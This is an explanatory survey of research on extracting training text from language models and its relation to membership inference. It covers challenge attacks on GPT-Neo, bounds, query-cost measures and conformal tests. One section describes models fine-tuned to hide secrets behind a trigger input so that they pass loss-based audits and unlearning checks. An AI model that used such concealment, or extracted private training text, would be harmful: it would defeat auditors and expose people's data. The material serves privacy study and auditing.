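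*Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2023) describes an entry from Delft University of Technology. The team first tried different decoding methods on 100 prefixes. With their best settings, one attempt produced the correct suffix for 28% of the prefixes, ten attempts for 58% and a hundred attempts for 69%.

For each of 15,000 prefixes, they then generated 100 candidate suffixes and kept the one with the lowest loss. They trained a classifier on 14,000 of the results to recognise correct suffixes from the text, the loss and the number of distinct candidates. The loss was by far the most useful of these. On the remaining 1,000 prefixes, the entry got 40.5% right before its 100th error, compared with 30.1% for the organisers' baseline attack. It scored 41.3% on the competition's validation set.

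The Delft team reports recall at a "10% false positive rate", by which it means 100 wrong guesses per 1,000 prefixes. After the team kept one candidate per prefix, 498 were correct and 502 were wrong, so accepting 100 of the 502 wrong ones would be a false-positive rate of about 20% in the membership game. About one in five of the guesses counted towards the score was wrong.

Published descriptions of the challenge disagree about how often its passages occur in the training data. Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023) write in *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* that each 100-token passage appears only once. Google Research, which organised the challenge, says only that each 50-token prefix has just one continuation in the Pile, and Zhang, Wen and Huang (2023) describe the data the same way in *ETHICIST*. A legal notice that occurs 500 times, always with the same next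 50 tokens, would satisfy this weaker condition. Repeated text is much easier to extract, so the challenge results shouldn't be read as win rates for text that the model saw once.

The organisers also chose passages that were fairly easy to extract. For every passage, GPT-Neo could produce the exact suffix from some prefix, possibly one longer than the 50 tokens that entrants received. Zhang and colleagues point out that success rates may therefore be higher than they would be on random prefixes.

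### How much of the attack is membership inference?

Yu and colleagues call this kind of attack "generating-then-ranking" and describe membership inference as the usual way to rank. Because the rules allow only one continuation per prefix in the training data, a candidate suffix is correct exactly when the combined passage is a member. A perfect membership test would therefore pick out the correct suffix whenever it was among the candidates.

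The Delft results show where the attack actually failed. On the 1,000 test prefixes:

- For 331, none of the 100 candidates was correct.
- For another 171, the correct suffix was among the candidates, but a wrong one had a lower loss.
- For another 93, the correct suffix had the lowest loss, but the classifier ranked it too low for it to count before the 100th error.

So in more than half of the failures, there was nothing for a membership test to find. The second group is also doubtful evidence for the view. Picking the candidate with the lowest loss for a single prefix means searching for the model's most likely suffix, and a decoding method can do that without a separate ranking step. Yu and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial continuations at each step. On their own test set of 1,000 challenge passages, greedy decoding produced 37.0% of the suffixes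 and beam search with two continuations produced 50.6%, close to the 49.8% that the Delft team reached by keeping the best of 100 candidates.

Membership inference has a clearer role when the attacker compares guesses for different prefixes to decide which to trust. Raw probability is a poor guide here, for the same reason that raw loss is a poor membership score. Zhang and colleagues note that a correct suffix made of common words can have a much higher probability than a correct one made of rare words. They therefore score each candidate relative to the others for the same prefix, multiplying its probability by the number of times it was sampled and dividing by the total of these products for all the candidates.

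For example, suppose a boilerplate prefix has two candidates with probabilities 0.20 and 0.18, an unusual prefix has two with probabilities 0.01 and 0.0001, and all four candidates appeared equally often. Raw probability ranks the boilerplate first, but calibration reverses the order, giving the leading candidates scores of 0.53 for the boilerplate and 0.99 for the unusual prefix. *ETHICIST* combined this score with a method for drawing out more memorised text and recovered 62.8% of the suffixes in its own test split of the challenge data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) examines how newer membership scores perform in attacks of this kind.

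The argument from practice is therefore strongest for attackers who cannot check their outputs against the training data. They must decide whether an output is training text, and that decision is membership inference. In the data extraction game, the challenger judges the output, and an adversary that decodes greedily never makes a membership decision.

### Turning an extractor into a membership test

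The proof doesn't depend on how the extractor works. Take any extractor that receives a prefix p and outputs a suffix. A membership adversary can use it as follows:

1. It receives a passage and splits it into a prefix p and a suffix s.
2. It runs the extractor on p and keeps s hidden from it.
3. It answers "member" if the extractor outputs s, and "non-member" otherwise.

If the passage is a random training passage, this adversary answers "member" exactly when the extractor would have won the data extraction game. Its true-positive rate is therefore the win rate. If the passage is not a training passage, it answers "member" when the extractor produces the right suffix anyway. Its false-positive rate is therefore the extractor's predictability. Subtracting one from the other gives

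membership advantage = win rate − predictability

The best possible membership adversary does at least as well as this one, so for every extractor

win rate ≤ best membership advantage + predictability

Suppose an extractor completes 1% of training passages and 0.05% of comparable passages that the model never trained on. The membership adversary built from it has an advantage of 0.95 percentage points. On a balanced set of members and non-members, it is right only 50.475% of the time, which is close to chance. But when it answers "member", it is right about 95% of the time, because it gives that answer twenty times as often for members as for non-members. An attack can therefore identify a few members very reliably even when its average accuracy is poor, which is why Carlini, Chien and colleagues measure attacks at low false-positive rates.

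The inequality also gives an upper limit on extraction. If no membership adversary could achieve an advantage above 0.5 percentage points, an extractor with a predictability of 0.05% could win at most 0.55% of its games. This conclusion requires a limit on every possible membership adversary. The failure of several published membership tests is not enough, because the extractor itself may be a better test than any of them.

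Salem and colleagues include a closely related theorem from Yeom and colleagues' work on attribute inference. The theorem applies to extraction when the missing part of the record is the suffix. It shows that any attribute-inference adversary can be converted into a membership adversary with the same advantage, but it assumes the adversary has the whole model rather than black-box access.

### The assumptions behind the inequality

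The membership adversary must have at least the access that the extractor uses. If the extractor sends 10,000 queries or reads token probabilities, the membership adversary must be able to do the same. Otherwise it cannot run the extractor, and the proof fails at its second step.

The win rate must also be measured on the passages that the membership game uses as members, and predictability on those it uses as non-members. This makes results from the GPT-Neo challenge hard to use, because the organisers kept only passages whose suffixes the model could produce from some prefix. Applying the same filter to text outside the training data would leave only very predictable passages, while leaving that text unfiltered would make the two groups incomparable. There is therefore no obvious predictability figure to subtract from the Delft team's 40.5%.

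The inequality still holds if the membership game excludes training passages from its non-members, provided the predictability figure uses the same rule. But the exclusion can give a membership adversary an advantage that does not come from the model, as in the example with the very common record x₀. The best membership advantage is then larger, and the limit on the win rate is looser.

Predictability depends on both the extractor and the text. For a random four-digit code outside the training data, no extractor can be right more than once in 10,000 tries on average. In the alarm-code example, the adversary that scored all 10,000 codes won every time, so the corresponding membership advantage is at least 0.9999. For a standard licence, predictability may be close to one, and the inequality then allows a high win rate with almost no membership leak. This is the main argument of those who consider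 extraction a separate game.

### A membership test that needs only text

The adversary in the proof discards useful information because it runs the extractor only once and ignores an output that differs from the true suffix by a single token. The test in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* uses the same principle but samples many continuations and gives credit for partial matches. One of its scores, coverage, is the share of tokens in the true suffix that belong to a sufficiently long run of text that also appears in the continuation. The test then combines the scores of all the continuations, for example by taking the highest, and classifies the text as a member if the result exceeds a threshold.

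The researchers report that this test outperformed earlier text-only methods and sometimes matched tests that use token probabilities. It tended to perform better with more samples, as one would expect if each sample is another attempt at extraction. They favour taking the highest score because they consider it unlikely that a model would accurately reproduce a passage it had not trained on; that is, they assume that predictability is low.

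Their evaluation shows why this assumption needs care. One of their datasets, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. The later articles cover events an older model could not know about, so their suffixes would be harder to guess even if the model had memorised nothing. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. They built another dataset from older and newer versions of the same article summaries, which keeps the topics similar but doesn't make the two groups identical.

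### Turning a membership test into an extractor

The reverse construction is just as simple to describe, but it requires testing too many candidates to be practical. Given a prefix, the adversary would try every possible suffix, run a membership test on each resulting passage, and output the one that passes. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, there are about 10²³⁵ possible 50-token suffixes.

No adversary could run that many tests, and even with unlimited time, false positives would ruin the attack. A test that wrongly accepts 0.1% of these candidates would accept about 10²³² wrong suffixes along with the right one. To expect fewer than one false positive, the adversary would need a false-positive rate below 10⁻²³⁵. The test's measured error rate would not be a reliable guide either, because the membership game measures it on realistic passages from the data distribution, while nearly all of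 the 10²³⁵ candidates are nonsense. A test that works well on real prose might behave quite differently on nonsense.

Generate-then-rank attacks avoid this problem by ranking only a short list of suffixes sampled from the model. With 100 candidates, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about one false alarm per prefix, which is manageable. But the correct suffix has to be on the list. If the model generates it with probability 0.1%, 100 independent samples will include it about 9.5% of the time. If the probability is one in a billion, they will almost certainly not include it.

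An attacker may be able to tell that a passage was in the training data but be unable to extract it. Suppose a target model gives each of the 50 suffix tokens a probability of 30%, and a reference model trained on similar data without the passage gives each of them 15%. The target model's probability for the whole suffix is then 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times higher, which is very strong evidence of membership. But plain sampling would generate the suffix with a probability of only 0.3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. Greedy decoding will also fail if a wrong token has a probability of 40% at any step.

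Salem and colleagues state a general result for this direction too, again from Yeom and colleagues' work on attribute inference. If a membership adversary has advantage A and the missing part has m possible values, there is an attribute-inference adversary with advantage A/m. The proof of a related theorem shows where the factor 1/m comes from. The attribute-inference adversary picks one value at random, uses the membership adversary to test whether the completed record is a member, and outputs the value only if the test is positive. It can succeed only if its pick is correct, which has probability 1/m. For a 50-token suffix, m is about 10²³⁵, so even a perfect membership test guarantees an advantage of only about 10⁻²³⁵.

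This guarantee describes the worst case and doesn't prove that extraction is hard. In the alarm-code example, m is 10,000, so the guarantee is at most 1 in 10,000, yet the adversary that compared all the codes always won. It ranked the candidates by the model's probabilities, which give more information than a yes-or-no test. An attacker can also use token probabilities to build a long suffix one token at a time, without trying every combination.

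The gap can be real because a model can reveal membership without revealing text. A contrived example is a system that stores only a cryptographic hash of each training passage, a fixed-length fingerprint that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and tells users whether a submitted passage matches. Anyone who has a passage can test its membership almost perfectly. Someone who has only the prefix would have to guess the suffix, which is practically impossible for 50 random tokens but easy for a four-digit code. Language models don't store their training data this way, so the example shows only that a high membership advantage need not lead to a high win rate.

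### When the adversaries know different things

A theorem in Salem and colleagues' survey seems to contradict the whole view. They prove that resistance to membership inference does not imply resistance to reconstruction. If a model can resist the supposedly weaker attack and still fall to the stronger one, the attacks can't lie on one scale. But the theorem concerns a different game from the prefix game, and its adversary knows far more:

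1. The challenger starts with a fixed dataset S of n − 1 records.
2. It draws a target record z from a prior, a distribution that represents what the adversary already believes about the target.
3. It trains a model on S and z together.
4. The adversary receives the model's weights, the training algorithm and every record in S, and outputs a guess at z.
5. It wins if its guess is within a set distance of z.

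This informed reconstruction game comes from earlier work by Balle, Cherubin and Hayes. The adversary has no prefix, but it has all the training data except the target record. The game is deliberately pessimistic, since a model that protects the record from this adversary should also protect it from ordinary attackers.

Salem and colleagues' Theorem 5 covers a version of this game in which the challenger samples S at random and draws the target from the same distribution. The theorem turns a membership adversary with advantage A into a reconstruction adversary with advantage A divided by the number of possible records. The loss is similar to that for a missing suffix, but larger, because the adversary must guess the whole record. For passages of 100 tokens, the number of possible records may be as high as 10⁴⁷⁰.

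The proof of Theorem 8, the negative result, uses a very simple model. Each training record is a single bit, chosen by a fair coin flip, and the model is just the sum of all the bits. In the membership game, the adversary sees the sum and one bit. Changing one bit barely affects the sum of a large dataset, so the adversary's advantage is at most 1/√n for n records, or 0.1% for a million. In the reconstruction game, the adversary knows the sum and all the other bits, so it can always find the missing bit by subtraction. If the other bits add up to 500,000 and the model is 500,001, the missing bit is 1.

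Salem and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and attribute it to the difference between the adversaries. The membership game measures average risk from an adversary who knows only the distribution of the data, while the reconstruction game assumes an informed adversary in the worst case. The example is not evidence that reconstruction is easier than membership inference for the same adversary.

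Their Theorem 13 restores the expected relation by giving the membership adversary the same information. In this stronger membership game, the adversary knows S and two candidate records, and must decide which one the challenger added before training. Suppose the target is equally likely to be either candidate and, with probability γ, a reconstruction adversary's output is within less than half the distance between the candidates from the target. The membership adversary can then run the reconstruction and choose the candidate nearer to the output. It is right with probability at least γ, so its advantage is at least 2γ − 1. A reconstruction that succeeds 90% of the time therefore gives a membership advantage of at least 0.8. In the example with the bits, subtraction solves both problems perfectly.

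Theorems 5, 8 and 13 are about this reconstruction game, so none of them directly settles how the prefix game relates to membership inference. Theorem 8 does not refute the inequality for the prefix game, where the membership adversary runs the extractor itself and must be able to do everything the extractor does. But it does show what can go wrong when the adversary lacks some of those abilities. *ETHICIST* reached its 62.8% by using 12,600 known pairs of prefixes and suffixes to learn a set of input vectors to place before each prefix. Learning them requires computing how small changes to the input affect the model's loss, which an attacker cannot do through an ordinary text interface. A membership test that sees only generated text could not run that extractor, so it could fail on the same model without contradicting the inequality.

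## The view that extraction is a separate game

If a passage is predictable, a model can output it word for word while giving almost no evidence of whether it trained on that passage. The inequality between the two games allows this case, and researchers who treat extraction as a separate game start from it. They argue that evidence that two training sets lead to similar models, such as a weak membership signal, does not show how rarely a model will output a given text.

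Liu, Evans and Xiong make the fullest case for this view in *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). They argue that membership inference and related games measure how far training raised a text's probability above its prior (the probability it would have had anyway), while extraction depends on the resulting probability itself. If training raises a text's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, that is a thousandfold increase, but an attacker who samples from the model will still almost never see the text.

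### Two more alarm codes

In the earlier alarm-code example, training raised the probability of the true code, 4821, from 0.0001 to 0.02, above every other code. Suppose instead that training raises it only to 0.002, and that the model gives 1234, a popular choice, a probability of 0.05 whether or not the sentence was in its training data. An adversary that scores all 10,000 codes and outputs the most likely one then outputs 1234 and loses. An adversary that samples once wins with probability 0.002. But a membership adversary that can read probabilities has a strong signal, because training made the true code 20 times more likely. The loss on that code is about 6.2 under the target model and 9.2 under the reference model.

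A model might give the ending of a stock phrase, such as the closing line of a business letter, a probability of 0.99 if the letter was in the training data and 0.98 if it was not. Greedy decoding would win the extraction game, but the membership adversary would learn almost nothing, because the loss differs by only 0.01 and ordinary variation between training runs would hide a difference that small.

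| Example | Probability without the record | Probability with the record | Ratio | Difference | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original alarm code | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 200 | 0.0199 | Correct |
| Alarm code behind 1234 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 20 | 0.0019 | Wrong |
| Stock phrase | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | Correct |

The difference column is the membership advantage of an adversary that samples once and answers "member" if the output matches. By that measure, the stock phrase leaks more than the code behind 1234, so the strong signal for the code depends on access to probabilities or many samples. In 1,000 samples, 4821 would appear at least once about 86% of the time if the model was trained with the record and 10% of the time if it was trained without it.

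Even though the model ranks 1234 above 4821, an adversary with a reference model may still extract 4821. It can rank the codes by how much training raised their probability, instead of by how likely they are. The ratio is 1 for 1234 and 20 for 4821, so this adversary outputs 4821 and wins, unless other codes happened to rise as much. If 0.1% of the codes rise 20-fold by accident, about ten wrong codes will have ratios as high as the right one. A signal strong enough to determine whether one given code was in the training data may therefore be too weak to pick that code out of 10,000. For a 50-token suffix, the adversary could not rank all the candidates. The example shows that membership inference is different from guessing the most likely answer, but it does not rule out extraction by every adversary.

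### Five games, four baselines

Liu and colleagues define extraction without reference to a prior. In their Definition 1, a defender lists the texts to protect as the extraction set. Extraction occurs if the model, given some input, generates a text in that set. The set contains a single suffix for a targeted attack and every protected passage of a given length for an untargeted one. It may also include close variants.

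The definition does not restrict the prompt, so the prompt may contain the passage itself. The 2020 definition of extractable text has the same loophole. The study's risk estimates avoid this problem because they prompt the model only with the text that actually precedes each passage.

The study then sets extraction beside four older games.

| Game | The adversary's task | Success without the model |
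|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy distinguishability | Tell which of two datasets, differing in one record, the challenger used | 1/2 |
| Reconstruction | Recover a record, knowing all the others | The chance of guessing it from the prior |
| Membership inference | Tell whether a record was in the training data | 1/2 |
| Attribute inference | Recover the missing part of a record | The chance of guessing it from the data distribution |
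| Data extraction | Output the suffix of a training passage | Not applicable |

The argument for treating extraction as a separate game depends on the last entry. Extraction has no baseline, whereas success in the other four games counts only to the extent that it exceeds one.

The table also shows that the separation Liu and colleagues draw is narrow and mainly concerns how the game is scored. If the missing part of the record is its suffix, attribute inference and extraction are the same task. The differences are that the extraction adversary has query access instead of the whole model, and that nobody subtracts a baseline from its success rate. Salem and colleagues had already classed extraction from language models as a black-box form of reconstruction.

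They challenge a chain of reductions that privacy researchers often rely on. Salem and colleagues call game A reducible to game B if, for some constant c above zero, every adversary against B has a counterpart against A with at least c times its advantage. A defence that limits the advantage in A then limits it in B too. Differential privacy distinguishability comes first in the chain, which suggests that differential privacy protects against the attacks in all the later games. Salem and colleagues warn that reducibility can mislead when c is tiny, as it is in the reduction from membership inference to reconstruction. Some of the reductions have never been of much practical use for long texts.

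To prove that extraction lies outside the chain, Liu and colleagues compare two upper limits under differential privacy with δ = 0. An adversary's advantage in telling two datasets apart is at most (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1). The probability of reproducing a text with prior p₀ is at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀)

At ε = 1 and p₀ = 0.3, these limits are about 0.46 and 0.54. The limit on extraction is higher whenever p₀ exceeds (e^ε − 1) / (3e^ε − 1), which is always below one third. For smaller priors the order reverses, and the study takes this as proof that low extraction risk does not limit distinguishability either.

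The conclusion is right, but the proof does not fully support it, because a higher limit does not show that any model reaches it. Simpler examples establish the conclusion. A program that ignores its training data and always prints the same famous quotation reproduces the quotation every time, yet its output gives an adversary no evidence of what was in that data. Conversely, the system that stores only hashes of its training passages reveals membership almost perfectly without revealing their text.

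### Risk as a number of queries

As a direct measure of extraction, Liu and colleagues propose the number of queries that an attacker would need. An interface is (l, b)-inextractable for a protected set if an adversary needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to make it output any l-token passage from that set. They take the scale from cryptography, where b-bit security means that an attacker's cost divided by its chance of success is at least 2ᵇ. If one try succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p tries on average, so

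b = −log₂ p

The attacker needs one try at b = 0, about 1,000 at b = 10, and about 4.3 billion at b = 32.

The probability p depends on the decoding method, so the study assumes the best decoding settings for the attacker. Suppose the true next token is the r-th most likely. At least r − 1 other tokens are as likely or more so, and no choice of top-k cutoff and temperature can give the true token a probability above 1/r. An attacker would approach that limit by keeping only the top r tokens and raising the temperature until they were nearly equal. For a suffix whose tokens have ranks r₁ to rₗ, this gives

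p ≤ 1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/rₗ

In the earlier Pythia example, the model ranked 49 of the 50 true tokens first and the other second, so the limit on p is 1/2 and b is 1. Top-k sampling with k = 40 produced the same suffix only 16.2% of the time. To reach 50%, an attacker would have to know that the 37th token needed a different setting from all the others. Liu and colleagues accept that no real attacker knows the ranks in advance, but they want a worst-case figure because a single leak can do irreversible harm.

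The estimate is a strict upper limit only if the interface returns probabilities for the whole vocabulary. If it returns only the top 20 tokens, as some commercial interfaces do, the study uses 1/r for those tokens and the model's actual probability for the rest.

Extraction can take far fewer tries in the worst case than with plain sampling. If 4821 were a single token ranked tenth, behind 1234 and eight others, extracting it would take ten tries in the worst case, compared with 500 by plain sampling.

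A single value of b has two limitations. First, the most extractable passage sets the value for the entire protected set, so one licence paragraph that the model recites under greedy decoding brings b down to 0. Second, b has no baseline, so a stock phrase that appears nowhere in the training data would also score 0. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues therefore report the share of passages below each level of b. They also estimate how easily someone could guess each text without the target model, which reintroduces the prior that the definition of b leaves out. For many 10-token sequences of web text, b was about 10 for guessing with a different language model and close to 0 with access to the target model.

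An attacker who will accept any protected passage has an easier task. If the set has M passages, the guarantee falls by up to log₂ M bits. With about a million passages and b = 32, it can fall to about 12 bits, or roughly 4,000 tries.

### Tests on GPT-2 and Llama

Liu and colleagues tested a small GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on web text and books.

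On about 900,000 overlapping 50-token windows of web text, they compared their estimate for Llama with top-k sampling at k = 40. The share that sampling could extract levelled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 tries, because the remaining suffixes that matter contain a token outside the top 40, which this sampling never picks. Their own measure has no such cutoff. This is good evidence that a fixed decoding method understates the risk from an attacker who can change the settings, though passages with very low-ranked tokens take many tries to extract under any settings.

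They also compared extraction with four membership scores on the fine-tuned GPT-2. The loss and Min-K, which uses only the passage's least likely tokens, are uncalibrated. The zlib and reference-model comparisons correct for how predictable the text is. The uncalibrated scores tracked extraction more closely. The reference-model comparison was the best of the four at identifying members but the worst at tracking extraction.

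Liu and colleagues use this result to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the two risks are correlated. Researchers who use raw loss will find a close link, and those who calibrate their scores will find a weaker one. The explanation is convincing, but it makes the close link less informative. Loss and generation probability are both computed from the same token probabilities, so part of the correlation between them follows from how they are calculated.

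The texts most vulnerable to extraction also differed from those most vulnerable to membership inference. Passages that were easy to extract tended to be either repetitive, such as form emails and notices, or so unusual that few continuations were plausible. Membership risk depended mainly on how much better the target model predicted the text than the reference model did. Liu and colleagues conclude that an audit limited to membership inference may miss the passages that are easiest to extract. However, some non-members were also easy to extract from GPT-2, both with and without fine-tuning. For these passages, ease of extraction describes the model's output but isn't evidence that the model trained on them.

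The measure is more useful for comparing defences. Llama could produce 20% of the tested book passages with b no higher than 32. Liu and colleagues then tested Tulu 3, a version of Llama tuned to follow instructions, after further training to discourage verbatim reproduction. The share fell to 0.4%, and to 0.03% when they also restricted the interface. A developer who wants to know what users can get out of a system can act on these figures without deciding whether each passage was predictable.

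### Secrets that loss-based audits miss

Membership scores can also mislead because most of them depend only on the probabilities that the model assigns along the passage itself. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) calls these local scores, which include loss, perplexity and the probability of each true token. Researchers use them to estimate counterfactual memorisation, which is a passage's average score when it is in the training data minus its average score when another passage takes its place. The paper proves that this quantity can be high for a secret that nobody can extract and zero for one that is easy to extract.

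A memorised secret can be unextractable if the model gives decoys the same probability. Take a vocabulary of 16 tokens and a random secret of four tokens. At each step along the secret, the model gives a probability of 1/4 to the true token and to each of three random decoys, and zero to the other twelve tokens. Every wrong branch also has four equally likely continuations. The model can therefore produce 4⁴ = 256 complete strings, all equally likely, with nothing to indicate which is real. If the secret were not in the training data, the true token's average probability would be 1/16 rather than 1/4, so a local score detects memorisation. But an adversary that may submit m answers succeeds with probability at most m/256, even if it can inspect the weights.

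"Unextractable" is relative here, because an attacker with enough patience would still find the secret. Before training, a blind guess had a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, and training has narrowed the search to 256 candidates. The protection grows exponentially with length, so a secret of 20 tokens built in the same way would leave about 10¹² candidates.

Che and colleagues checked that ordinary training can produce this pattern if the data contains it. In one experiment, a small model learned the branching structure and ranked the true string 26th among the 256 candidates. In another, with Pythia-410M, a loss test separated the secrets from unseen text perfectly, but lists of 16 guesses contained the secret in only one of 16 trials, the rate expected by chance. It is not known whether models ever develop this pattern from natural text.

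The opposite construction is a model that outputs the full secret in response to one unrelated input, but behaves throughout the secret's own text exactly like a model never trained on the secret. A local score does not use the probabilities that follow the unrelated input, so it shows no memorisation.

In practice, the concealment was only partial. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B to contain hidden secrets of this kind. Prompting with the special input recovered at least 98% of the secrets, while prompting with a secret's own prefix recovered none. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best of the commonly used membership tests found 8% to 23% of the secrets with one or two tokens. It found 94% to 98% of the 16-token secrets, because the models had also learned how the later tokens follow from the earlier ones. The likelihood ratio attack, which needs reference models,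 separated secrets from non-members perfectly at every length. The attack failed only against a system that left the model unchanged and kept the secret in a separate lookup, which is closer to hiding a file beside the model than to memorisation.

The result matters most for audits of parties who might want to hide something, because the construction requires control over training or over how the system runs. Che and colleagues tested this with deletion requests. They applied two unlearning methods, meant to make a trained model forget particular text, until the model passed a standard check that it no longer reproduced the secret when given the secret's prefix. For secrets inserted in plain form, extraction fell from 92% to 2–4% on Pythia and from 83% to 8–12% on Qwen. Models with hidden secrets passed the same check, but the special input still recovered 81–100% of those secrets.

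This is consistent with the inequality, because a membership adversary that may use the special input can run the extractor and detect the secret. The construction shows a limitation of local scores, not of membership inference in general. The query-cost estimate of Liu and colleagues would also miss the hidden secret, because it uses token ranks along the passage's own text, even though their definition covers any input.

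### Predictable text and the people in it

If the extractor and the membership adversary have the same access, the extractor can have a high win rate while the membership advantage stays low only on predictable text. Che and colleagues similarly argue, in reply to the April paper, that any text that stays extractable under differential privacy must already have been fairly guessable. The case for a separate game then depends on whether it matters that a model reproduces text it would have produced without training on it.

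Reproducing predictable text plainly doesn't matter when the text is the closing line of a business letter, but Liu and colleagues have other texts in mind. A famous novel under copyright may be highly predictable because many sources quote it, but that does not give a developer permission to reproduce it. Likewise, if a model prints someone's home address for a stranger, that person is exposed whether training on a particular page raised the probability of that output from 0.0001 or from 0.98.

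The counter-reply is that such harm is not leakage from the training record. Salem and colleagues draw this distinction between attribute inference, where the challenger picks the target from the training set, and model inversion, where the challenger picks it from the whole population. Suppose a model was trained on many email addresses from one company, all in the form first name, dot, surname. It may complete the address of an employee, Jane Doe, who appears nowhere in its training data. This exposes her address, but through a pattern in other people's records. Salem and colleagues consider it debatable whether this is a privacy risk. They note that such an attack can return information about people who were never in the data, or even about records that do not exist.

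The two sides are concerned with different terms of the same equation. For a membership adversary built from an extractor, the win rate is the sum of its advantage and the extractor's predictability. Let the probability without the record stand in for predictability, which the inequality measures on comparable text. A single sample of the stock phrase then gives

0.99 = 0.01 + 0.98

Someone responsible for what the model outputs cares about the 0.99, while someone who wants to know what this record contributed cares about the 0.01. Harm to the wider population, like the harm to Jane Doe, is part of the 0.98. For the original alarm code and an adversary that scores every code, the equation is 1 = 0.9999 + 0.0001. The two sides have almost nothing to disagree about here, because the total and the record's contribution are nearly equal.

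The counter-reply is weaker when the training data repeats the same information many times. Suppose a person's address appears on 50 web pages. Removing one page might lower the address's probability from 0.99 to 0.98, the same figures as for the stock phrase. But the address is still predictable only because the other 49 pages remain, and a model trained without any of the 50 might give it almost no probability. Che and colleagues explicitly treat other copies as background knowledge in their game, because the prior includes everything an adversary could infer from the rest of the training set. In a membership game about all of the person's records together, most of the 0.98 would count as leakage.

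The dispute over such an address is therefore largely about whether to remove one page or every page that mentions it before measuring predictability. The choice also affects the remedy. A developer can protect the address by removing all 50 pages and retraining the model. Jane Doe has no record to remove, so only a restriction on the model's output, or on what it learns from her colleagues' addresses, would help her.

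## The view that an extraction claim needs a control group

The dispute over predictable text is about how much of a win rate to count. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), some of whom also wrote the 2025 study of memorised books, propose measuring the part due to predictability and excluding it. They argue that producing a training passage is evidence of memorisation only if the model produces comparable unseen text much less often. The unseen passages serve as controls, like untreated patients in a medical trial.

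### Prompts that contain the answer

The need for controls is most obvious when the prompt contains the target text. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model tuned to follow instructions, the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry and told it to repeat them exactly. It did so for 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 entries from after its training data ended. It was copying the prompt in both cases, so the 70.1% is not evidence of memorisation.

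In the data extraction game, the adversary can't put the suffix in the prompt because they don't have it. An auditor usually does, because testing whether a model memorised a particular text starts from that text. The auditor's search for a prompt that elicits the text may end up putting part of it in the prompt.

Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed a search of this kind in 2024. Their method looks for a short prompt that makes the model output a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt has fewer tokens than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues applied a version of it to Llama 2 13B. For the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", they found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token target. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals. The method therefore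 counts Brunson's remark as memorised, even though he made it long after the model's training data ended.

This demonstration is weaker than the first. The Brunson prompt passed by a single token and reused several words of the remark, whereas the Gretzky prompt reused none, so a penalty for overlap might separate the two cases. The researchers had also loosened the success condition from exact greedy output to a geometric mean probability of at least 90% per token, because prompts that the original code marked as successful often failed when run. At exactly 90% per token, sampling would produce Gretzky's line about 17% of the time and Brunson's about 9%. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that passing this version of the test doesn't prove memorisation, though it doesn't show that the model had failed to memorise Gretzky's line.

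Cooper and colleagues raise a similar objection to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which prompts models with detailed plot summaries of book passages and counts any matching run of five or more words towards extraction. The study discards five-word runs that also appear in the prompt. However, a model could still assemble a match from names and phrases in the summary, and nobody can tell how often this happens without controls.

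### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a rule with a five-step conformal test, a statistical method for judging a new observation by its rank among known ones.

1. The tester fixes the whole procedure in advance: the model, the decoding method, the rule for choosing prompts, the score, and the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α. The score is usually the generation probability of the suffix.
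2. The tester draws N controls in the same way as the passages under test, with the same source, format and length.
3. The tester runs the procedure on every control and records its score.
4. The tester scores the passage under test (the candidate) in exactly the same way and computes its p-value:

   p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

5. If p is at most α, the tester claims that the model memorised the candidate. Otherwise the tester makes no claim.

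The last step is equivalent to setting a threshold at the K-th highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down, and requiring the candidate's score to exceed it.

Suppose nine controls have generation probabilities of 0.30, 0.08, 0.02, 0.01, 0.004, 0.001 and three zeros, and the tester accepts a false-positive rate of 20%. K is then 2, and the threshold is 0.08. If a candidate has a probability of 0.15, only one control scores at least as high, so the candidate's p-value is 2/10 and the tester claims memorisation. A candidate with a probability of 0.08 ties with the second control, so its p-value is 3/10 and the tester makes no claim.

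At a false-positive rate of 10%, K is 1 and a candidate has to exceed 0.30. At 5%, K is 0 and the tester can never claim extraction, because the smallest possible p-value with nine controls is 1/10. A rate of 5% requires at least 19 controls, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

If the candidate is an unseen passage drawn in the same way as the controls, the ten scores are exchangeable, so the candidate's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With α at 20%, the tester makes a false claim only if the candidate ranks in the top two, which happens two times in ten. This guarantee holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or why some texts score highly. Ties can only lower the error rate, because they count against the candidate.

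The test also handles "repeat after me" prompts without a special rule. About 70% of the controls get the maximum score of 1, so at any reasonable α the threshold is 1 and no candidate can exceed it.

The guarantee is an average over the sets of controls a tester might draw. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, K is 5. The true error rate is above the certified level for 44% of possible sets, though it stays below about 0.18% for 95% of them. The guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time, so a tester who ran 5,000 unseen passages through the test at 0.1% should expect about five false claims. Using the standard correction to keep the chance of any false claim at 0.1% would require about five million controls. A candidate that fails the test may still be memorised in a way that this prompt or decoding method does not reveal.

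### The Wikipedia experiment

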